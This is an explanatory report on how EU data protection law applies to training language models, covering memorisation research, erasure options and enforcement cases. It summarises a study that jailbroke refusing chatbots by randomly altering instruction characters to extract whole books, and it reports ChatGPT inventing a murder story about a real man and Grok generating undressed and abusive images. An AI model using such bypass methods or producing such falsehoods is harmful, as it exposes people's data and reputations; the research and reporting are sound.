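Sources also disagree about how Germany voted. noyb says that the Council approved the text with German support, while Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Rudl's account of the vote is more convincing because it names the dissenting countries and reports the German government's reasons. Germany wanted an impact assessment and a shorter waiting period for cookie requests, and Cornelißen adds that it considered trade secrets too weakly protected. None of these objections concerns Article 88bis, the AI clause, so Germany may have been content with that clause while voting against the package, which would explain noyb's statement.

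### Stray sensitive data and coded data

The Commission proposed a new exception to Article 9 for using special category data to develop and operate AI, as Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains. The Council's October text limits the exception to sensitive data that end up in the training set incidentally. A developer that finds such data must delete them. If deletion is technically impossible, the developer must keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

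The Council's May draft set out the conditions in more detail. The developer must have tried to avoid collecting sensitive data and must document how well its measures work. It cannot use the exception if it needs the sensitive data for its purpose, and the exception does not cover what users type into the finished chatbot. Under these rules, a developer might leave out medical forums and search the remaining text for mentions of illnesses. If it later found Marta's post, it would delete the post from the dataset. If the model had memorised the post and removing it meant rebuilding the model, the developer would have to block answers that revealed her asthma.

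This solution is more honest than the Cologne court's because it recognises that Article 9 applies and requires developers to act before anyone complains. But the duty to delete begins when the developer identifies the data, so a developer that searches less thoroughly has less to delete. Authorities would have to check how well developers search as well as what they delete.

The Commission also wanted to change the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for a company that cannot identify anyone from it. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the October mandate keeps the existing definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation. Under the new Article 25a, pseudonymised data are not personal for a third party that cannot identify the people in them, which largely writes *EDPS v SRB* into the law. A processor working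 for the original controller is always bound by the GDPR.

The two versions differ on what happens when coded data are passed to someone who can identify the people they describe. Under the Commission's proposal, the data would become personal only for that recipient. Under the Council's October text, according to Cornelißen, passing them on counts as processing personal data. A data broker could therefore not avoid responsibility by making sure it never learned any names.

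This rule could help an AI developer that bought coded hospital records, but it would help less with ordinary text. If someone replaces Marta's name with a number but leaves in her finishing time, her asthma and the date of the race, the published results may be enough to identify her.

### Access requests, automated decisions and research

The Commission's November 2025 proposal would let companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. On a literal reading, that could affect the Uber drivers who used their files to calculate their pay. The Court of Justice's ruling in Brillen Rottler is narrower, because it requires the company to prove abuse. The Council's October mandate would also make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests. Cornelißen notes that the Council did not explain in its press release how far this goes.

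The Commission proposed that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Marta's bank could then automate her loan refusal even though it receives only 40 applications a day. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the fact that the Council's first draft, from early 2026, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22.

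That draft also seemed to drop the Commission's definition of scientific research. In their May draft, the governments discussed research in the preamble instead. They would presume that reusing data for research is compatible with the original purpose, but a company could not qualify just by calling its work research. Otherwise, corporate AI laboratories might use that label to avoid the compatibility test.

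The October mandate would also change cookie banners by letting users refuse with one click and then making the site wait four months before asking again for the same purpose. The Commission had proposed six months, as well as a browser setting that would send people's choices to every site, much like the signal that twelve American states already recognise. The Council removed the browser setting, so Europeans would still have to refuse one site at a time.

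Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, and only then can negotiations with the Council begin. Rijo reports that MEPs have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, and that noyb rated 248 of those from the centre-right EPP group as weakening privacy. Until an agreed text takes effect, developers have to justify their training under the existing GDPR.

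## Personal data inside a trained model

Suppose the developer that copied the running forum deletes its copy of Marta's post after training. It still has the model, whose weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusted. If the weights contain personal data, the developer processes her data whenever it stores or runs the model, and she can demand access, correction and deletion. If they don't, her rights cover only the training text, what users type into the chatbot and what comes out of it. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) notes that existing data protection law does not directly address how to classify information held in weights.

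### How a post becomes weights

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word, and replaces each with a number. Training the model to predict the next token in Marta's post changes a huge number of weights very slightly. Later texts change the same weights again, so nobody can open the finished file and find the line about her asthma.

Most of what a model learns this way is general, such as which words tend to follow "finished the". But if the same sentence appears on 500 web pages, each copy pushes the weights in the same direction, and the model may learn to complete it word for word. Researchers call this memorisation. For example, no general pattern of language predicts the digits of a phone number, so a model that reliably completes somebody's number must have memorised it from the training text.

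However, a model can make a true statement about a person without having memorised it. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which language models inferred traits such as location, gender and income from people's Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy. A chatbot could guess Marta's income from her messages even if its training text never mentioned her. It could also invent a figure that happens to be right.

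### What researchers have extracted

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) summarises early studies, which found that models memorised more when they were larger, when a text appeared more often in the training data and when the prompt contained more of that text. The usual test gives the model 50 tokens of a known training text and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. The test works for short passages but does not show how much of a long text a model can reproduce.

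Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation and, if the answer was close enough, kept asking for more. Two models complied immediately. The other two refused, so the researchers made random changes to the instruction, such as replacing letters with similar-looking characters, until one version worked. Getting around a model's safeguards in this way is called jailbreaking. These are their results for the first Harry Potter book:

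| Model | Altered instructions tried | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank them. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books under copyright, recovered 10% or less. A famous novel is also very different from Marta's post, because the web has many copies of the novel and quotations from it. The study shows that weights can hold long texts almost word for word, but it provides little evidence about a post that appeared once.

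Staufer looked at facts about people. The method measures how improbable a model finds a statement, using the negative logarithm of its probability, and checks how far the figure falls when the statement names the person. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose "This person has asthma" scores 9, and the same sentence with Marta's full name scores 5. The name has lowered the score by 4. If similar names lower it by 1 on average, then

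association = (9 − 5) − α × 1,

where α sets the strength of the correction. With α at 1, the association is 3. The correction matters because a name can hint at facts such as nationality even if the model has learned nothing about the person. Staufer then calculates the same figure for false alternatives, such as diabetes, and counts the fact as learned if the true answer comes first.

Tests on 200 people and 15 models, ranging from 410 million to 70 billion weights, showed that models memorised more about people with a greater presence on the web, and that larger models memorised more. An Olympic runner is therefore probably much more exposed than Marta.

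The risk also depends on what an attacker already knows. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) notes that prompts copied from the training text extract more personal information than prompts based on a person's name. Someone who has the first half of Marta's post may be able to extract the rest, though they could probably also read it on the forum. Language may matter too, because models tend to memorise more in languages that have less training text than similar languages, according to research described in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). That could leave people who write in smaller European languages more exposed.

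Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, so they can't easily check what personal data it retains. *Hubble* (2025) avoided this problem by training new models on text with biographies and chats inserted. In its initial experiments, even small models trained on chat histories indirectly revealed what the people in the chats were like, which a test that looks only for copied sentences would miss.

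### Hamburg's case that models store no personal data

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper, argues that language models do not store personal data. In its example of a woman called Mia Müller, the model holds fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and weights that make some fragments more likely than others to follow. "Ller" often follows "Mü" in German, but this gives no information about Mia. IP addresses and vehicle numbers can be personal data because they point to a particular device or car, and through it to a person, but according to the paper, fragments and weights do not point to anyone in this way.

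The Hamburg commissioner also doubts that successful extraction would change this. An attacker needs expertise and time, has to compare the output with the original training data to know whether it is real, and may break German law by overcoming the safeguards. The commissioner therefore considers extraction a disproportionate and possibly illegal effort, which would exclude it from the means that count when deciding whether somebody is identifiable. The Danish authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing AI models to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results.

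The Danish comparison works for simple models. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) points out that the few numbers in a linear regression are summary statistics. A model with billions of weights, however, is large enough to store details of individual records.

Hamburg's argument about fragments is too broad, because it would also imply that a paper file contains no personal data. No single letter in the file is about Mia, but together the letters can spell out that she lied. In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB takes the view that information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection.

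The argument about effort is better, but newer evidence has weakened it. Two of the four models that Ahmed and colleagues tested reproduced most of a book on request, with no jailbreak. An earlier attack cost only $200, but the commissioner argues that this covered 25 million queries and not the expertise or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text. A researcher needs that comparison to prove memorisation, but a stalker who gets a phone number from a chatbot can check it by calling.

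Other German authorities take a different view. *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, by A&O Shearman, reports that the state's authority thinks numbers that encode data may identify a person. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), says that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. In a copyright case, *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German court found that text memorised in a model can be an infringing copy. That ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues described it, and copyright law does not define personal data. But if a model can contain a copy of a song lyric, it is difficult to argue that it could never contain a sentence about a person.

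### The EDPB's test

Under the EDPB's approach, whether a model is anonymous is decided case by case. A model whose purpose is to supply personal data from its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can never be anonymous. Any other model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that anyone could extract their data directly from the weights or that a user could obtain it through prompts, even by accident. The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

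The result can depend on who has access to the model. A hospital model that 20 employees use on a secure computer faces fewer kinds of attack than one anyone can download. Output filters make it harder to extract personal data through prompts, but they don't protect against someone who has the weights. Removing duplicates and personal details before training helps in both cases.

The developer has to document all this. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it may conclude that the developer has breached the accountability principle.

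The EDPB returned to AI models in its July 2026 draft on anonymisation. If someone prompts a model with details about Marta and learns something new about her, the model may fail the inference criterion. A developer can check whether the answer depends on her records by retraining the model without them. This is easy for a small statistical model, but a large language model would need another full training run for each person tested. The draft lets a developer that cannot do this, for instance because it has deleted the dataset, show instead that the answer could have come from general knowledge. That argument may work if the answer is that a marathon runner owns running shoes, but it is less convincing if the answer is that Marta has asthma.

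Developers test models for leaks by attacking them. In one common attack, membership inference, the tester looks at how the model handles a record and guesses whether the record was in the training data. Brännvall and colleagues explain why a failed attack is weak evidence that a model is safe. If a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand, one flag is expected by chance in a sample of 1,000 training records, and a few more would be hard to distinguish from chance. The test could miss a leak that affects several people in every thousand, but the law requires the risk to be insignificant for each person. The researchers want authorities to treat these tests like laboratory measurements, with a stated detection limit and margin of error.

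Differential privacy offers stronger evidence. The developer usually adds random noise during training, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record, or any one person's data, can change the model. The limit holds whatever an attacker knows, but more noise makes the model less accurate.

The EDPB's approach fits the evidence better than Hamburg's, since some models clearly reproduce training text and others may not. It is also very demanding, because a developer that scraped posts by millions of people would have to show that the risk is insignificant even for the most exposed of them. Few large language models would probably pass, especially if anyone can download the weights. Many companies that only run someone else's model would then be processing strangers' personal data, which may be partly why Hamburg's approach appeals to businesses.

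### Access: what the company can look up

If Marta uses her right of access under Article 15, the developer can search any training text it still has for her name or forum username, and it can give her the chats from her own account. It cannot list everything the weights contain about her.

The developer may not know which posts are Marta's. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft open for comments until 30 October, points to Article 11 of the GDPR, under which a controller that does not need to identify people for its own purposes need not collect extra information just to answer their requests. Marta would have to supply something that identifies her data, such as the address of the forum page. To make this easier, the draft recommends that developers publish a searchable list of the pages they scraped, with dates. She could then at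 least check whether the forum was on it.

She could also ask the chatbot about herself, but the answer would be poor evidence of what the weights contain. The chatbot may have searched the web, guessed or made something up, and if it gives no information about her, another prompt might still produce the post. A method like Staufer's is more systematic, but it can only check facts that the tester already has, so Marta would have to tell the company about her asthma to find out whether the model has learned about it.

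In Hamburg's view, the company would not have to give her any data from the weights anyway. In the EDPB's view, it might have to search the model for her data if the model fails the anonymity test, but nobody has a reliable way to find all of it.

### Accuracy: the man ChatGPT called a murderer

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill the third and was serving 21 years in prison (Fortune, 2025). The answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town, according to Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children*. Those details could make an acquaintance more likely to believe the rest.

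In March 2025 noyb (2025) complained on his behalf to the data protection authority in Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. noyb accused OpenAI of breaching the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d). OpenAI replied that it was still reviewing the complaint, and that the answer came from a version of ChatGPT it had since made more accurate by adding web search (BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). ChatGPT also displayed a warning that it could make mistakes. A noyb lawyer said this was not enough, because a company cannot spread false information and then add that it may not be true.

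The Decoder could not reproduce the answer in ChatGPT or four other chatbots, but chatbots vary their answers, so this does not show that it never appeared. noyb said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats was switched off and that other accounts had produced the same claim, but it did not publish proof. Without the full conversation, outsiders cannot rule out that Holmen's earlier prompts influenced the answer.

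The case also shows why a chatbot is harder to correct than a database. If a bank records the wrong birthday, an employee can change the entry. But the story about Holmen may never have existed in the training text. The model could have combined a few true details with the pattern of a crime report, leaving no false entry to find. Even the Hamburg commissioner would let Holmen demand correction, because the output is personal data whether or not the weights contain any. The company would then have to stop the chatbot from repeating the claim, probably with a filter.

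In its web scraping draft, the EDPB (2026) says that if developers expect a model to produce personal data, those data must comply with the accuracy principle. It recommends reliable sources, spot checks and a record of when the developer collected each text. These measures should help with outdated facts, but they would not necessarily have protected Holmen, since a model can combine accurate texts into a false story. Web search may help more, though mainly for people who have information about them online.

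A company might argue that its chatbot's purpose is to write plausible text, and that the law requires accuracy only in relation to that purpose. This argument might work for a tool that writes crime novels, but it is much less persuasive for a product that people use to look up facts. A small warning does not change how they use it.

### Erasure: retrain, unlearn or filter

If Marta has a right to deletion, the company can remove her post from the training set fairly easily. To deal with the model, it has three main options:

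| Method | What it removes | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the post | The post's entire influence on the model | A full training run, with access to the rest of the data | The same fact may appear in other texts |
| Machine unlearning | Some or all of the model's ability to reproduce the post | Usually far less than retraining | No guarantee that the data are gone |
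| Output filter | Nothing from the weights; it blocks certain answers | Little | Jailbreaks can get past it, and people with the weights can leave it out |

Retraining is the only one of these that reliably removes the post's influence, but no company will retrain a large model for one runner. Staufer reports that Google receives an average of 47,000 requests a month to remove web addresses from its search results. A developer that received anything like that number could not retrain for each one. Some researchers divide the training data so that a deletion affects only part of the model, but the developer has to do this before training. A developer could also collect requests and leave the posts out of its next model, but Marta would have to wait, and the old model might remain in use for years.

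Machine unlearning changes the existing weights. One method trains the model to become worse at predicting the unwanted text while keeping its performance on other text. Another looks for the weights involved in recalling a fact and edits them. The developer first has to know what to remove, which is the same problem that arises with access requests. It is also difficult to confirm that a fact is gone, because a model's knowledge is entangled.

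Staufer cites several studies in which supposedly removed information came back through jailbreaks or after a little further training. If brief training on related text can restore a fact, the unlearning probably suppressed it without erasing it. Suppression may still protect Marta from an ordinary user, but it would be wrong to tell her that the company has deleted her data.

The company can put a filter in place within hours. The filter might check each answer for Marta's name together with a mention of asthma. To do this, the company has to keep a record that Marta has asthma, even though the aim is to forget it. The filter may also miss a misspelt name or an answer in Portuguese, and it could block harmless answers about another Marta with the same surname. In the experiment on books, random spelling changes were enough to get past one model's safeguards and extract nearly a whole novel.

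In its draft on web scraping, the EDPB accepts that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. If special category data appear in a chatbot's answers despite the developer's precautions, the EDPB tells the company to block them immediately, for example with a stronger filter, and to consider unlearning later. If unlearning can one day guarantee deletion, it may replace filters or retraining. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) calls the draft unusually candid about this technical limit. The limit leaves people with a weaker remedy than the word "erasure" suggests, which makes it more important to keep their data out of the model.

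### When the training itself was unlawful

For a model that a developer trained without a legal basis, the EDPB's 2024 opinion considers three situations.

In the first case, the model still contains personal data and the developer uses it. An order to delete those data would also stop the developer from using them in the chatbot. Without such an order, the authority has to judge how far the original violation affects the later use. If the developer relies on legitimate interests to run the chatbot, the unlawful training counts against the developer in the balancing test.

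In the second case, another company runs the model and must check its origins before doing so. The EDPB lets the depth of the check depend on the risk, so a shop that uses a chatbot to answer delivery questions may not need to investigate as thoroughly as a hospital.

In the third case, the developer trained the model unlawfully but has since made it anonymous. The GDPR does not apply to running an anonymous model, so the earlier violation does not make its use unlawful. The GDPR still applies to new personal data that users type in. Hamburg's data protection authority reaches the same result for every language model, because it thinks none of them contain personal data.

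This could reward a developer for breaking the law first and cleaning up afterwards. But the EDPB says an authority can still punish the original training and even order the developer to delete the model. To decide whether deletion is proportionate, the authority can consider the seriousness of the violation, the risks to people, the amount of data, and whether a remedy such as retraining is technically and financially feasible. Deleting a face recognition model trained on 5,000 stolen photographs would be easier to justify than deleting a general chatbot because of a few unlawfully used web pages.

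The US Federal Trade Commission has acted more directly, by requiring companies to delete algorithms developed from personal data. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models and algorithms developed with users' photos. The FTC had accused the company of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping photos after users deactivated their accounts. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had allegedly collected from children without proper parental permission.

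These orders rest on the principle that a company should not keep a product it made from data it had no right to use, even if the product reveals nothing about anyone. They therefore did not depend on whether anybody could extract a photo or a child's weight from the models, which avoids the dispute between Hamburg and the EDPB. But both cases ended in settlements, so no court tested the remedy, and both concerned specialised software. To act, the FTC also needs a deceptive or unfair practice, or a breach of a specific law such as the one on children's privacy. If a company scraped Marta's public post without promising her anything, the FTC would have much weaker grounds to act than a European authority, which could start from the missing legal basis.

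## Enforcement against AI companies

Italy's case against OpenAI is Europe's best-known attempt to punish a developer for training a model without a legal basis. It began with a software bug that, on 20 March 2023, showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats instead of their own. The bug could also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards, according to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

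The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, began investigating and soon had wider concerns. OpenAI had not properly told people that it was training on their data, and it seemed to have no legal basis for doing so. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI intended the service for users over 13 but did not check their age. On 30 March the Garante provisionally ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users.

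On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions:

| What the Garante required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Tell people, including non-users, how it trains on their data | Published a privacy policy that covered training |
| Let non-users object to training | Put a form online for people across Europe |
| Let people correct false information about them, or delete it if correction is impossible | Took requests by form or email, but was still researching how to make corrections |
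| Show users the privacy notice before they register | Added links to the home, login and registration pages |
| Stop using the contract as its legal basis for training on users' data | Chose legitimate interests |
| Let users object to training on their chats | Offered an opt-out form |
| Ask users their age | Refused new users under 13 and asked older children to confirm a parent's consent |
| Plan a system that verifies age | Chose an outside company, Yoti, that September |
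| Run an information campaign agreed with the Garante | Gave a newspaper interview and bought newspaper space without the Garante's agreement |

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order. Most of the changes concerned notices, forms and age checks. The Garante did not make OpenAI retrain its models, and people had to ask if they wanted their data kept out of training.

The investigation continued, and in November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach, had not informed people properly, had no system to verify age and had not run the campaign it was supposed to in 2023. OpenAI also had not shown that it identified a legal basis before it started processing people's data for training.

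OpenAI had given the Garante a risk assessment, but its first draft was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's public release. The date does not prove that OpenAI had ignored the question earlier, but the accountability principle requires the company to prove that it complied.

### An office in Dublin

While the Garante was investigating, the Irish DPC became OpenAI's lead authority. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug, and the DPC recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante sent the DPC the part of the case about continuing violations and based its own fine on those it considered finished before that date.

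On 18 March 2026 a Rome court annulled the whole decision (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). It accepted the first of OpenAI's ten objections, about competence, and did not examine the other nine. The judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that if a company creates its main establishment in an EU country during an investigation, the case moves to that country's authority, unless another authority has already made a final decision.

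The Garante argued that the opinion covered only continuing violations, because the EDPB had written that the issue arose "mainly" with those. The judge thought "mainly" meant the opinion could cover finished violations too. She also objected that the Garante's distinction would require a court to examine the violations before it knew which authority had the power to examine them. Other authorities with ChatGPT investigations had passed their files to Dublin, which she took as support for her reading.

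The court therefore neither cleared OpenAI nor found against it. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the DPC to take up the alleged violations (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga doubt that it can, arguing in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) that a lead authority gets its powers from the company's establishment and that OpenAI had none in Ireland when it launched ChatGPT. If they are right, the ruling removed the Garante's power to act without giving it to another authority.

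Their concern is strongest for the unreported breach. A company must report a breach within 72 hours of learning about it, so any violation was over long before the DPC became the lead authority. The concern is weaker for training, because the DPC can examine how OpenAI now uses personal data. But that would be a different case, about a product with notices and opt-outs that the first ChatGPT lacked.

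Christakis and Monga also warn that other companies could use the ruling. About a dozen authorities are investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company with no establishment in the EU. Under the Rome court's reasoning, every pending case would fail if DeepSeek had an EU establishment recognised a month before the first fine. A company can't get this recognition immediately. OpenAI's came almost eleven months after it set up the subsidiary, but the Garante took much longer than that to reach its decision.

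The ruling may not be final. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court in June 2026. There is little sign of an Irish inquiry into ChatGPT's launch. The Data Protection Commission's annual report lists X, TikTok and Meta, but not OpenAI, as subjects of large cross-border inquiries that reached a key stage in 2025.

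### Companies with nothing to lose in Europe

After fining OpenAI, the Garante fined Luka, the American maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in April 2025 on similar grounds: no adequate legal basis, a poor privacy notice and no age checks. It had blocked Replika in February 2023 because of the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people, before it acted against ChatGPT. It also opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained its model.

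The largest fines have gone to Clearview AI, an American face recognition company that copied billions of photos from the web so that police forces could search for people by their faces. Between 2022 and 2024, the Italian, Greek, French and Dutch authorities fined it a total of €90.5 million. They established violations easily, because Clearview had no legal basis for turning people's photos into a biometric database.

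Collecting the money is much harder. Clearview has no office in the EU, denies that the GDPR applies to it and has largely ignored the fines. The Dutch authority said it would investigate whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible, and noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025. Managers who want to travel to Europe may take a criminal case more seriously than a fine on their company.

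The Garante acted against DeepSeek within days. In January 2025 it asked the company what data it collected and whether it used them for training. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante then ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the ban was still in place in March 2026 and had effectively excluded DeepSeek from the Italian market.

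A ban is more useful than a fine against a company that needs European customers but keeps no money in Europe. A ban would do less against Clearview, which has no European customers.

### What the DPC gets by asking

The DPC is the lead authority for most of the large AI companies in Europe, and it has mainly negotiated with them. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X, formerly Twitter, from training its chatbot Grok on European users' public posts. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead authority had used such powers against AI before. X agreed to stop, and the case ended in September when the company made that commitment permanent.

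The undertaking covered only posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of public posts for Grok. The inquiry covers the legal basis, purpose limitation and transparency, and the DPC was still gathering information at the end of 2025.

In March 2025 LinkedIn told the DPC that it planned to train generative AI on European members' data. After the DPC's recommendations, LinkedIn narrowed the plan, explained it better and added protection for minors, according to LexisNexis' *Irish DPC prompts LinkedIn to narrow and justify GDPR legitimate interests* (2025). The DPC did not approve the training and said it would keep monitoring it, much as it did with Meta.

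The newest disputes are about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users and may need access to their accounts. The DPC found that X was training its models on information about other people gathered through its agent, Grok Bot, and asked it to stop. X confirmed in November 2026 that it had suspended this use, according to a POLITICO report cited in EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026).

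To see why this worried the DPC, suppose Marta emails a friend about her asthma, and the friend uses an AI agent to sort her inbox. The agent reads the email. Marta doesn't know the agent exists, so she cannot object to it, and an opt-out in her friend's settings helps her only if her friend uses it. If the company then trains on the email, Marta's health data may end up in a model because of someone else's choice.

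Several companies that had planned to train AI on private communications have now promised not to, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December. The DPC called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and said that it does not comply with the GDPR. Several of the companies also promised not to train on special category data, though the DPC is still discussing this and other issues with them.

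This is significant because the companies gave up their plans without a fine or a court case. But their promises cover only training, so the agent can still read Marta's email to sort her friend's inbox. The DPC says it will continue to look at other risks of agents.

### 180 products and the 72%

In September 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) published a review of its work between 2021 and 2025 on about 180 AI products and services. The companies involved included Apple, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and X (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The products included language models, recommendation systems, face recognition and age checks. Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that AI made up 25% of the DPC's engagement with companies. Generative AI made up 79% of that AI work, or about a fifth of all engagement.

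The Data Protection Commission's review, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), describes this supervision as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. Most of the engagements on AI ended with recommendations.

Woollacott (2026) writes in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that 72% of "decisions" by the DPC's supervision staff involved transparency issues. "Decisions" is misleading, because the review's charts count the issues cited in AI-related recommendations. The figure therefore seems to mean that 72% of the recommendations cited transparency issues. It does not mean that 72% of the products broke the law, because the DPC may recommend a clearer notice for a product that nobody has used yet, and the figure excludes products that needed no recommendation.

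Still, the figure suggests that AI companies often have trouble with what should be one of the easier principles to follow. The DPC criticised notices that were hard to find, were not written for users or covered features people did not use. It also told companies that explaining the processing afterwards does not make up for failing to do so beforehand. Some companies had reasons for saying little. Describing fraud detection in detail, for example, may help fraudsters avoid it.

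The DPC says its supervision has led to significant improvements in legal bases, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children. Outsiders cannot check this self-assessment without the companies' original plans, which are mostly confidential.

### Brazil, South Korea and Canada

Authorities elsewhere have used similar methods, sometimes against the same companies. In June 2024, Meta changed its privacy policy to allow training on public posts. On 2 July, Brazil's ANPD ordered Meta to suspend the change or pay 50,000 reais (about €8,000) a day. The ANPD lifted the order on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users, make it easier to object and leave out the data of children under 18 for the time being.

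Meta's pause in Europe, which began that June, lasted almost a year, compared with two months in Brazil. Users got similar improvements in both places. The ANPD published its order, so Brazilians could at least see straight away what it objected to.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission took a softer approach to DeepSeek than Italy did. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in February 2025 on the commission's advice. In April the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text they typed into the chatbot, to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. DeepSeek had stopped sending that text by then, and downloads resumed a few days later. The Korean method worked because DeepSeek cooperated there, whereas it had told Italy's Garante that European law did not apply to it.

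The Korean commission also dealt with the ChatGPT bug that set off the Italian case. The bug caused a leak that affected 687 people in South Korea, and in July 2023, about four months later, the commission fined OpenAI 3.6 million won (roughly €2,500) for reporting the leak too late. The fine was too small to deter a large company and hardly worth contesting.

Canada's federal privacy commissioner investigated ChatGPT together with the commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. They started in 2023 and published their findings in 2026, so it took them longer than the Garante. The federal commissioner cannot fine companies or give them binding orders, and has to go to court if a company ignores a recommendation. The three provincial commissioners can issue orders, and in 2021 they ordered Clearview to stop collecting people's photos and delete those it had. A British Columbia court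 upheld that province's order in December 2024.

### Orders and agreements compared

Formal action can be as fast as negotiation if the authority uses an emergency order. The Garante banned ChatGPT ten days after the bug, and the ANPD stopped Meta six days after its new policy took effect. Fines are much slower. OpenAI's came 19 months after the ban and was annulled 16 months after that.

The Garante could not easily repeat its 2023 ban today, because OpenAI now has a lead authority in Ireland. Under Article 66 of the GDPR, other national authorities can still take urgent measures in their own countries for up to three months. Regulators especially need to act quickly on AI training, because a developer cannot reliably remove data from a finished model. The DPC would protect Marta better by stopping a company before it trains on her email than by fining it five years later.

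Negotiation gives the public less information than a published decision. The DPC's statement of 4 December does not name the companies that had planned to train AI on private messages, so people cannot tell whether their own email provider was one of them. Secrecy may be necessary for cooperation, because fewer companies would show the DPC an unfinished product if they expected the details to become public.

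A formal decision can set a precedent, but only if it survives any court challenge. The Rome court's ruling helps companies decide where to open an office, but doesn't address how they may train a model. Negotiation has so far produced more usable guidance on training, because the DPC's talks with Meta led the DPC to ask for the EDPB's 2024 opinion. Neither that opinion nor a statement by the DPC is a court judgment, so if a company insists on training on private messages, the DPC will have to prove its case from the beginning.

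It is less clear whether fines or agreements last longer. Courts have annulled the fines on OpenAI and Amazon, and Clearview has not paid. Agreements are easier to get but often narrow. X promised in 2024 to stop using one batch of posts, and by November 2026 the DPC was asking X to stop using data from Grok Bot. Gerke's *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* describes that second pause as provisional. A promise to a court, like the one X made in 2024, is probably more reliable than a promise to an authority, because breaking it can have its own legal consequences.

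The DPC's approach therefore seems better for stopping a particular plan before it does damage, but it is a poor way to settle what the law allows. That requires finishing a formal case such as the inquiry into Grok.

### What a rule about personal data can reach

The GDPR can apply to a harm from AI if the harm involves personal data, even if the data are public or false. Clearview used photos that anyone could see, and ChatGPT's false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen was still personal data.

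Fake images are covered for the same reason. In late 2025 and early 2026, X's users could upload a photo of a real person and have Grok undress them. They used ordinary photos from the web, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The DPC opened an inquiry into such images in February 2026, separate from the one about training.

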